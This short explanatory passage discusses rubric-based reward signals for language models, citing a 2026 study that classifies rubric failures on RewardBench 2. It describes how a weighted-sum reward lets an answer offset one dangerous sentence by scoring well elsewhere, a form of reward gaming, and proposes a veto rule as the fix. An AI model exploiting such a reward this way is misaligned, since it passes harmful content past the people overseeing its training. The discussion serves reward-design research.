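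People can read and correct a rubric, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network. But a rubric can omit something important, and a language model can misapply a good criterion. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) classifies such failures on RewardBench 2, with a separate category for errors that don't come from the rubric. If the reward is a weighted sum of the criteria, an answer can also make up for one dangerous sentence by doing well on everything else, the same problem faced by the taxi company that wanted to limit accidents. The rubric's author can prevent this by adding a rule that no number of other points can outweigh.
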